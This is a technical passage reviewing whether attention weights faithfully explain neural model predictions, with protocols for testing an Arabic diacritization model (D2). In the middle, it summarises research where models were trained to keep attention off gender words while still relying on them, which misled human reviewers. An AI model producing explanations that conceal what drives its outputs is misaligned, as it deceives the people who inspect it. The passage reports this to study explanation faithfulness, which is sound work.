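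To see how much attention weights differ between ordinary models, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random seeds. The weights were fairly stable on a set of short film-review sentences. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much from seed to seed that the adversarial weights looked much less unusual.

These experiments establish that a map is generally not the only one that could have led to the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this for some classification tasks. They reply that attention offers one explanation, and that another possible explanation does not make it false. This is correct in the limited sense that the network did multiply its vectors by the learned weights, whatever prediction other weights would have produced.

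But a map can accurately record this step even if the step had no influence on the result. To claim that the letter got its ending because the preposition had a large weight, one has to know that other weights would usually have changed the output. An adversarial search doesn't show this, because it looks for a single exception. Shuffling is better evidence because it samples ordinary alternatives. For many of the texts that Jain and Wallace tested, the shuffled weights worked nearly as well as the originals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections weaken this result less than the adversarial one.

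### Tasks where the weights matter

If a model doesn't need attention, there may be little point in using the weights to explain its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore retrained their classifiers with the same fixed weight for every word. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for types of anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on the other three datasets, two of which they dropped from their later tests. But a small loss here, as in the retraining of D2 without attention, doesn't show that the original model ignored its weights.

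In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained and tested models with uniform attention weights. They also took models with learned weights and, at test time, either made those weights uniform or shuffled them. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU.

| Task | Original score | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform only in testing | Shuffled only in testing |
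|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Altering a trained model's attention weights hurt performance more than retraining it with uniform ones, which is a good reason not to rely on retraining alone. The effect varied much more between tasks, which Vashishth and colleagues attribute to the source of the query. In the review classifiers, the query is one learned vector shared by all texts, so a word's score depends only on its own vector. They argue that attention then works as a gate that controls how much of each word passes through, and that its weights do not explain a prediction. In the other tasks,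 the query depends on a second text or on the translation so far, and they consider those weights interpretable.

The result for inference between sentences has a simpler explanation. The classifier in the basic model receives only a weighted average of the vectors of one sentence, the premise. The other sentence, the hypothesis, can influence the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the model has no information about the hypothesis, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The weights in this model matter, but they would matter just as much if they followed a pattern that no human could interpret.

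This would also explain why *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different weights when it applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and inference. If the weights are the only route for essential information, a model can't change them much and still give the same answers.

Vashishth and colleagues also showed annotators the three words with the largest weights. For film reviews with the original weights, the annotators found these words relevant 84% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the top three words mostly looked irrelevant, but the model's accuracy only fell from 91% to 84%. A map can thus look sensible even when the model's accuracy hardly depends on it.

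D2 has features of both groups. Its queries come from letters, so its weights depend on more than the word being weighted, as in the inference model. But it also has a bypass path, so uniform weights would probably damage it far less than they damaged the inference model.

### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith ran the closest published test to cross-level attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained models to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models were flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical attention networks, described earlier, where they altered only the sentence weights. Their documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, which is similar to the 19 other words that a letter in D2 can attend to. However, the hierarchical network has no path around the sentence attention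 and uses the same query for every document.

Serrano and Smith set one weight to zero and rescaled the others so that they again summed to 1. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training. They then compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. The table shows the results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test documents.

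| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changed the label | Only removing the random sentence changed it | Removing the top sentence left it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 90.9 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 85.6 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 89.8 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 89.6 |

The sentence with the highest weight was much more likely to matter than a random one, so the weights contain information about importance. But removing that sentence usually left the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith suggest this is because documents often repeat the relevant information, so any one of several sentences would be enough.

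To deal with this, they removed items one after another until the label changed. A good importance ranking should need few removals. They ranked the items by weight, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Ranking by weight usually beat a random order but often did worse than ranking by gradient. In ten of 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the weight ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the weight ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

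The gradient with respect to a weight is close to the item's effect per unit of weight, described in the previous section, and the gradient times the weight is close to the item's contribution. The product was often slightly better than the gradient alone. This experimental result supports the advice to calculate contributions instead of reading weights directly.

The encoder again made a large difference. Flat models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until most of the words had been removed. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the label changed much sooner, and with no encoder it changed sooner still. In the models without an encoder, the weights ranked words by importance about as well as the gradients did, or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results, Serrano and Smith's indicate that attention is a better guide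 when each vector mainly represents its own word.

Rescaling also gives the removed word's weight to the others, which matters when there are few items. In the invented example, removing the first word moves the gap by −0.530, although that word contributed only 0.133, because the second word gains most of the first word's weight.

### Useful weights and hidden information

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word separately, and combined its word vectors using attention weights fixed in advance. On the diabetes data, the F1 score was 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.503 with weights from an adversarial model, 0.699 when the small network learned its own weights, and 0.753 with weights from the LSTM model. The order was the same for film reviews, except that the adversarial weights scored lowest.

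The LSTM's weights evidently pick out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter count this in favour of attention as explanation, saying that the weights capture a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. But an explanation of a prediction has to be about the model that made it. A list of informative words describes the text, and the model may not have used those words.

The adversarial models predicted almost as well as the originals, but their attention weights were of little use to the small network on three of the four datasets. Their encoders had probably moved the relevant information into the vectors of other words.

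Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that attention maps can mislead. They trained models to predict from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Gender was a useful clue in their data, as removing words like "she" and "Mr." lowered an LSTM model's accuracy from 96.4% to 93.3%. They trained another version to keep its attention away from such words. The share of attention on them fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%, and the accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Three people who saw highlighted examples judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the altered model's.

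Pruthi and colleagues also studied a related task, identifying a person's gender from a biography. After training, they set the remaining weights on the gender words to zero. The LSTM model still got more than 99% of cases right, because its encoder had passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

These models computed their misleading weights themselves, so the objection that a network would never produce such weights doesn't apply. Nobody trained D2 to hide anything. The result shows that a small weight is poor evidence that a recurrent model ignored a word, but it doesn't show that ordinary models compute misleading weights. If information about the word has already moved to another vector, changing the weights can't reveal that the model depends on the word either.

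### Raising attention in language models

Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested language models that generate text. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model hold on to earlier context, and whether attending to them more would improve this. In every layer and head, they added a constant δ to the attention scores of these function tokens, at the same point where a mask would act. At the largest setting, δ = 2, each function token's weight grows about 7.4 times relative to an unbiased token's before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. They then checked that attention had shifted. Five tokens back, the mean weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B,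 from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

Changing the attention weights did not change behaviour in any consistent way. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.53 at longer ones, with a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mainly describes a model's processing and does not control it. They think function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, which fits this view because each comma adds a new vector.

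The null result is useful, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The researchers verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. All four models are base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Adding attention to a whole class of words may also not help, even if the model depends on the attention it already gives to some of them. Removing that attention would test this dependence more directly.

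In a second experiment, Dangal and Shakya asked models to retrieve one of several facts and compared the results with how quickly attention declines with distance. At 80 tokens, mean attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, relative to its level at five tokens. The models ranked the right name above all the distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. The model whose attention declined least did best and the one whose attention declined most did worst, which seems to contradict Dangal and Shakya's conclusion that the rate of decline failed to predict retrieval. With only three models, one of them much smaller than the others, this doesn't establish a link, but it isn't evidence against one either.

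Other work shows that increasing attention to the right tokens can change a model's behaviour. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that make models follow instructions better by raising attention to the instruction, including one that adds a fixed bias across all heads, much as Dangal and Shakya did. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) suggests that the choice of token matters because extra weight on a token achieves little if its value vector has no bearing on the output.

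The amount of attention alone is a poor predictor of behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison covered 36 matched cases and measured attention without changing it, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the attention weights.

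### A protocol for a cross-level module

D2 is well suited to this kind of test because it has a single attention layer, and changing the attention weights doesn't affect the letter vector g on the bypass path. In D3, each predicted label affects the next letter, so a researcher would have to supply the same previous labels in every run.

The test should include only letters whose predictions depend on the rest of the sentence. When ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi gave D2 each word without its sentence, its prediction changed for only 6.5% of letters, so an average over all letters would hide any effect on these. They also ran D2 on whole sentences in one pass instead of in overlapping windows, which raised the letter error rate only from 1.85% to about 2.0%. Testing the model this way would give one map per letter instead of up to ten, although many sentences would be longer than those it was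 trained on.

For each chosen letter, the researcher keeps all the vectors fixed and does the following:

1. Give every other word the same weight.
2. Shuffle the learned weights among the words 100 times, and record the median change and the range.
3. Set the largest weight to zero and rescale the rest. Do the same for a randomly chosen word and for the word with the largest contribution.
4. After each change, record the TVD over the 15 labels, the gap between the two leading labels, and whether the predicted label changed.

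The table applies these changes to the invented example. The last two columns show the total gap when g and the constant terms add 1.5 and when they add 0.05. A positive total means damma and a negative one means kasra.

| Weights | Values | Gap from attention | Total with 1.5 | Total with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.067 | 1.433 | −0.017 |
| Uniform | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.100 | 1.400 | −0.050 |
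| One shuffle | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 0.292 | 1.792 | 0.342 |
| Another shuffle | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | −0.571 | 0.929 | −0.521 |
| First word removed | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | −0.597 | 0.903 | −0.547 |
| Second word removed | 0.881, 0, 0.119 | 0.236 | 1.736 | 0.286 |
| Adversarial | 0, 0.378, 0.622 | −0.067 | 1.433 | −0.017 |

Shuffling the attention weights shows that they matter here. Uniform weights change very little, so testing only those would suggest the opposite. When the bypass path contributes 1.5, none of the changes alters the label, but the gap moves by as much as 0.53, so it is important to record both.

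Two results would count against a map. If shuffling the weights barely changes the gap for letters that depend on context, then how the weight was divided made little difference, even if the heatmap looks grammatical. If removing the top word has no more effect than removing a random one, the weights do not rank the words by importance. Adversarial weights like those in the last row would not count against the map, because they show only that other weights can produce the same prediction.

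If removing the top word has a consistently larger effect, the map has passed a real test, but proximity could still explain the result, as it could for D2's two successful maps. A fair comparison would use sentences in which the top word is not the nearest one, and check which of the two words has the larger effect when removed. Retraining D2 from several seeds, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their classifiers, would also help. If equally accurate copies produce different maps, a pattern in one of them may be weak evidence of how the design handles Arabic grammar in general.

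*Concept-Grounded Attention* (September 2026) follows a similar rule for a different mechanism. It pairs every measurement of attention with the same measurement taken with the mechanism off, and with a controlled comparison of outputs. Nobody appears to have published a test like this on D2. Neither AlKhamissi and colleagues nor ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi report changing the trained model's attention weights. The code is public, so the experiment would need little more than a modified attention function.

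## Testing a map by changing the input

The tests in the previous section change D2's attention weights but not the sentence, so they can't measure what a context word contributes along the bypass path. Changing the word itself affects both the attention path and the bypass path. If a map gives a preposition most of the weight for a noun's case ending, blanking out that preposition should change the prediction more than blanking out any other word.

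### Occlusion

The simplest test removes one word, runs the model again and measures the change. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the effect of word i as

f_c(x) − f_c(x with x_i = 0)

where f_c is the model's score for label c, x is the whole input, and x_i is the word's input vector, which the test sets to zeros. A positive difference means that the word supported the label. A variant called omission leaves the word out altogether, so the words on either side become neighbours. In both versions, a sentence of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model.

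Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and scored each word by the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For a bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" had the largest average effect. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them, such as "lacks" in a positive review that said "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". Scores for the correct label help find what misled a model, but explaining a prediction would require scoring the label the model chose.

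Testing one word at a time can go badly wrong when words interact. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use two small functions of four inputs, each of which is either present or absent:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

With all four inputs present, both functions equal 1. Removing any single input from f₃ changes nothing, so all four occlusion scores are 0. In f₄, removing x₁ or x₂ alone lowers the output by 0.7, and removing x₃ or x₄ alone lowers it by 0.3, so the scores add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to explain.

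D2's sentence about "his colleague" may be a case of the first kind, because the model might predict the right ending from either of the two prepositions before the noun. Li and colleagues handle redundancy by searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Their search needed reinforcement learning, but a letter in D2 has at most 19 context words, so a researcher can try removing every pair, at most 171 in all.

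### Gradients

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a change without making it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of f_c with respect to every word's vector. Two common scores are

‖∇f_c(x)_i‖ and ∇f_c(x)_i · x_i

where ∇f_c(x)_i is the part of the gradient that belongs to word i. Bastings and Filippova call the first sensitivity and the second saliency. A model can be very sensitive to changes at some position although the word that is there now contributes little. Multiplying by the word's own vector takes account of what is there.

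Gradients fail when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although setting the input to zero would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over m steps from a neutral baseline b to the real input:

(1/m) Σ_k ∇f_c(b + (k/m)(x − b))_i · (x_i − b_i)

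In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is about 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

For D2, x_i would be a word's fastText vector. The gradient runs back from the label through the classifier, both LSTMs and the attention, so it includes the bypass path. Bastings and Filippova argue on these grounds that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered has no compelling reason to use attention weights. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, as Jain and Wallace did, instead of using the gradients directly. The argument is sound on coverage, but experimental results conflict on whether gradients rank words better.

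### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most such experiments use two scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label and r the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

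They compared attention with simple gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of a text. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven datasets. It beat a random ranking by 0.071 on film reviews and by at most 0.024 elsewhere. For inference between sentences, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than random words (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). On two datasets of long documents, however, attention was far better than the other methods at matching the passages marked by human annotators. These results fit an explanation that is plausible but not very faithful.

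The raw scores are hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues show this with two functions that simply add up weighted inputs, so that the true contributions are known. One spreads its weight over four inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4), while the other relies mostly on a single one (0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2). The perfectly correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. In trained networks the differences are larger. On the same dataset, the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They recommend rescaling each score by the best and worst possible values for that input:

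normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts, the researchers use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's prediction then changes, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

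Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example in which someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. The altered input is always the mask symbol alone, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's prediction for that input, which comes largely from accidents such as the random starting weights. The occlusion score still correctly measures what this network does, but much of the score doesn't reflect what the model learned about words, although people expect it to.

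How much this matters depends on the removal method. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models per dataset and measured how much accuracy fell. Using the mask symbol or blocking attention to the removed tokens reduced accuracy the least. Replacing tokens with zero vectors, as in the occlusion formula above, gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower for BERT on short film reviews.

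Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs too, by adding a copy of each example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and raised it by up to 22.9 points on damaged inputs. It also lowered the best comprehensiveness score found by random search on a set of yes/no questions, from 55.8 to 31.6 points. A large part of the original score had apparently come from the models' poor handling of missing text.

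D2's training included blanked-out words, so setting one word to zeros, or two or three in a window of 20, gives it the kind of input it was trained on, but blanking out the whole sentence around a word does not.

### Words with and without their sentence

The most useful published test on D2 removes the entire context. ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi run the model twice for each word, once inside its sentence and once alone, and compare the two labels predicted for each letter. They do the same with TD2, their version of D2 built from transformer layers.

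| | D2 | TD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters whose label changes | 6.5% | 24.6% |
| Error rate without the sentence | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| Error rate with the sentence | 1.85% | 2.44% |
| Errors among the changed letters, with the sentence | 11.2% | 5.5% |

The last row lets us work out what changed. In D2, the sentence corrected the label of about 5.7% of all letters, made a correct label wrong for about 0.5%, and replaced one wrong label with another for about 0.2%. Context therefore matters a great deal to D2's accuracy, although it changes the labels of only a small minority of letters.

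For the other 93.5%, D2 predicts the same label with or without the sentence, but the attention still gives each of these letters weights that sum to 1 over the other words. The map for a sentence of ten four-letter words has 40 rows of nine weights. At D2's average rate, the context would change the label in only two or three of those rows, but a heatmap draws all 40 in the same colours. If a reader picks a row at random and finds a large weight on a sensible word, the row will usually belong to a letter whose label doesn't depend on the context.

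But a label can stay the same while its probability changes. The sentence might raise the model's confidence in a fatha from 0.6 to 0.99, and this comparison would count the letter as unaffected. ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi also have a soft mode that compares the scores behind the labels. They ran it on D2, processing each sentence in one pass. In that setting, the label changed for 6.8% of letters, while the sentence raised the score by more than 0.1 for 15.2% of letters and by more than 0.01 for 21.8%, though a rise of 0.01 is hardly worth explaining. Since this mode looks only for increases, the share of letters with some change in score is probably higher.

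A lone word is also an unusual input for models that trained on windows of ten words, and TD2's results suggest how much this can matter. With the full sentence, TD2 is nearly as accurate as D2. With the word alone, D2 gets about 93% of letters right and TD2 only 75%. Both models read the same Arabic, so the gap can't come from how much context the text requires. TD2 may cope badly with isolated words, or it may have learned to rely on context where it didn't have to. D2's practice with blanked-out words may have helped it. D2's letters also can't attend to their own word, so in a one-word input the attention has nothing to attend to, and its output depends on how the code handles an empty list.

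The comparison also can't show which word in the sentence mattered, or whether it had its effect through the attention. ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi describe TD2 as joining each word's vector directly to the vectors of its letters, and they don't mention cross-level attention. If that description is complete, TD2, the model whose labels change most with context, has no cross-level map.

The original work had a different purpose, so none of this is a flaw in it. Skilled readers read fully marked Arabic more slowly, so ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi wanted to mark only the letters that a reader couldn't easily guess, and they used the changed labels to choose them. The same method is a good first filter for studying attention, because it finds the letters where context has some influence to explain.

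### Attention to audio frames

Speech-to-text models provide a larger comparison between cross-attention and the effects of changing the input. Their cross-attention connects coarse units to finer ones, as attention from words to characters does. Each piece of output text attends to a sequence of vectors from the audio encoder, one for every 40 milliseconds of sound.

Researchers tested three such models, all trained from scratch. One, with 125 million parameters, transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million, transcribe and translate English and Italian. To make the saliency maps, they hid random patches of the audio's spectrogram 20,000 times and recorded the effect on each piece of output. They then correlated these maps with the attention maps.

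Single attention heads correlated poorly with saliency. In the fifth of the English model's six decoder layers, the correlations for individual heads ranged from 0.37 to 0.52, but the average of the eight heads' weights reached 0.58. The early layers had almost no relation to saliency, with a correlation of 0.11 for the first. Averaging over all layers as well as heads gave results close to those of the best single layer, so one doesn't have to know in advance which layer is best. Across models and tasks, these overall averages correlated with saliency at 0.49 to 0.63.

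The researchers summarise this by saying that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance. They also hid the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio, to exclude the effect of information mixing inside the encoder. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, which they report as 52% to 75% of the relevance. Mixing therefore accounts for part of the mismatch, but attention only partly captures relevance even for the vectors it is applied to directly.

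These percentages are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100. A correlation of 0.5 means that attention statistically accounts for a quarter of the variation in the saliency map, not that it found half of what mattered. At 0.75, it accounts for a little over half the variation. The saliency maps are also estimates, so even a perfect explanation might not reach a correlation of 1. And the comparison used raw attention weights, so some of the gap could come from differences in the value vectors.

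A second result avoids these difficulties. The researchers removed the audio frames that each map ranked highest, 5% at a time, and measured how quickly the English transcription deteriorated. On this measure, where higher is better, attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to the same time resolution scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3. Attention was thus a fairly good guide to when the important sound occurred, but it cannot show which frequencies mattered.

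### Comparison with random explanations

Removing a fifth of a text will often hurt a prediction whichever fifth is removed, so a high comprehensiveness score may be weak evidence for the explanation. In one example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), removing the selected steps of a language model's reasoning gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but those steps did better than random ones only 19% of the time.

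Their framework builds the random comparison into the test. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

NSR = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction, and NSR is normalized score retention. If the score is 0.78 for a complete review, 0.50 for an empty one, and 0.72 for just the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", then NSR is 0.79. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size, and the explanation's win rate is the share of these sets it beats. An uninformative explanation would win about 50% of the time. Because the random sets damage the text in the same way, the comparison also removes some of the distortion from unusual inputs.

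Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples per task. They tried both deleting the unselected tokens and replacing them with tokens from other examples. The table shows the win rates of attention, averaged over all heads and layers, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Inference between sentences | News topics |
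|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
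| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention usually did better than chance, but by very different amounts. The most striking result was for Llama 3.2 on inference between sentences, where attention did very well under deletion but worse than random under replacement. The same model's gradients scored about 83% under both methods. In five of the 28 attention comparisons, changing the method moved the win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. Masking, which replaces each unselected token with an "unknown" symbol, would have changed the results even more. In a smaller test of GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with masking.

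Under deletion, 18 of the 56 results were below 50%: four for attention and 14 for gradients, which often ranked a function word such as "a" highest. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong for those at 49%, but half of the 18 were below 45%. The gradient results weaken Bastings and Filippova's case for preferring saliency, at least where saliency means a simple gradient. DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had slightly better sufficiency on five of them. Sufficiency is closer to the win rate because both keep the top-ranked tokens. The better method evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

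The results of the Arabic tweet sentiment test were just as uneven. Under deletion, attention's win rate ranged from 37.1% for Llama 3.2 to 72.6% for Mistral, where the win rate for gradients was only 39.9%.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that look right to people do better on this test. For three models on inference between sentences, they measured how much the selected tokens overlapped with those marked by human annotators. The correlation between overlap and win rate stayed between -0.033 and 0.033, with 351 to 493 examples per model. Samples of this size could miss a small correlation, but looking right to people was clearly no evidence that a heatmap was faithful.

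The models are small and old by current standards, and some were bad at the tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 got 31% of the inference questions right, about the same as guessing among three labels, so there may have been little reasoning to explain. Its attention win rate on short film reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% when only the wording of the prompt changed. A win rate is therefore best read as a result for one model, prompt and method of removal.

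### A procedure for one letter

D2 is small enough for a thorough test of a single letter. The sentence should fit in one window of 20 words, so that there is only one map.

1. Predict the letter's label with the sentence and without it. If neither the label nor its score changes noticeably, there is probably no influence of context to explain, whatever the map shows.
2. Choose the predicted label and its closest rival, and record the gap between their scores for the full sentence.
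3. Set the vector of one context word to zeros before it enters the word encoder, run the whole model again, and record the new gap. Repeat this for every context word.
4. Rank the words by the size of the change and compare this ranking with the attention weights.
5. Repeat the test with a different kind of replacement, and occlude pairs of words to look for redundancy.

In the last step, replacing the preposition with a verb or a noun would be a better test than replacing it with another preposition. Swapping one Arabic preposition for another leaves the noun in the same case, so the prediction should stay the same even if it depends on there being a preposition.

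In the invented example used earlier, the gap between damma and kasra was 1.43 when the bypass path and constant terms supplied 1.5. Suppose that occlusion gives these results:

| Context word | Attention weight | Gap after occlusion | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.090 | 1.40 | 0.03 |

The map gives the first word the largest weight, but removing the second word has five times the effect. No single occlusion changes the label, but removing the second word lowers the probability of damma from 0.81 to 0.69 when only these two labels are counted. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs of words, so Kendall's τ is 0.33. With 19 context words, most effects will be close to zero and their order mostly noise, so checking whether the word with the largest weight also has the largest effect is more informative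 than τ. A random choice would be right about 5% of the time. Over many letters, a rule that always picks the nearest word is a fairer baseline than random choice.

When the map and the occlusion test disagree, the weight-removal test from the previous section helps explain why. Removing only the second word's attention weight raised the gap from 1.43 to 1.74, whereas removing the word itself lowered it to 0.82. The word's vector therefore supports kasra through the attention, although the word's total effect supports damma. The difference must come from information about the second word that the word encoder has already passed to the letter's own word or to other words in the sentence, and the second word's column in the attention map doesn't include that information.

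## Comparing a map with grammar, morphology and word alignment

Linguists can often say which word determines an Arabic noun's case, which letters make a Spanish adjective feminine, or which German word an English translation corresponds to. Researchers can therefore score a map by how often its top item matches the expert's choice. They can do this for thousands of examples, which is much better than discussing four heatmaps. But the score measures agreement with the expert, and Basu and Chakraborty found no link between agreement with human annotators and faithfulness.

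### Letters and morphemes

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, made this comparison for the letters inside words. They trained a convolutional network, which examines groups of one to six neighbouring letters, and a bidirectional LSTM to predict labels such as tense, gender and number from a single word without its sentence. Neither network had an attention layer, so Godin and colleagues compared grammar with attribution scores, not attention weights.

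They computed the scores by contextual decomposition, a method that other researchers had devised for LSTMs and that they extended to convolutional networks. It splits each quantity z inside the network into two parts:

z = β + γ

Here β comes from a chosen set of letters and γ from everything else. A convolution adds up one term per letter, so it is easy to split. The next step, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, so the split depends on which part is added first. Suppose the chosen letters supply 3 and the rest −2, so that the output is 1. Adding the chosen letters first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding them second raises it from 0 to 1. The method averages the two increases and sets β to 2, which leaves −1 for γ. β and γ sum exactly to the output, though the division between them is an approximation. The letters' score for a label is W · β, where W holds the classifier's weights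 for that label.

Godin and colleagues tested on 278 Finnish, 340 Spanish and 137 Swedish word-label pairs, with the letters responsible for the label marked by hand. In *económicas*, for example, *a* marks the feminine and *s* the plural. For a two-letter morpheme, they ranked every set of two letters in the word by its contribution to the correct label and checked whether the morpheme came near the top.

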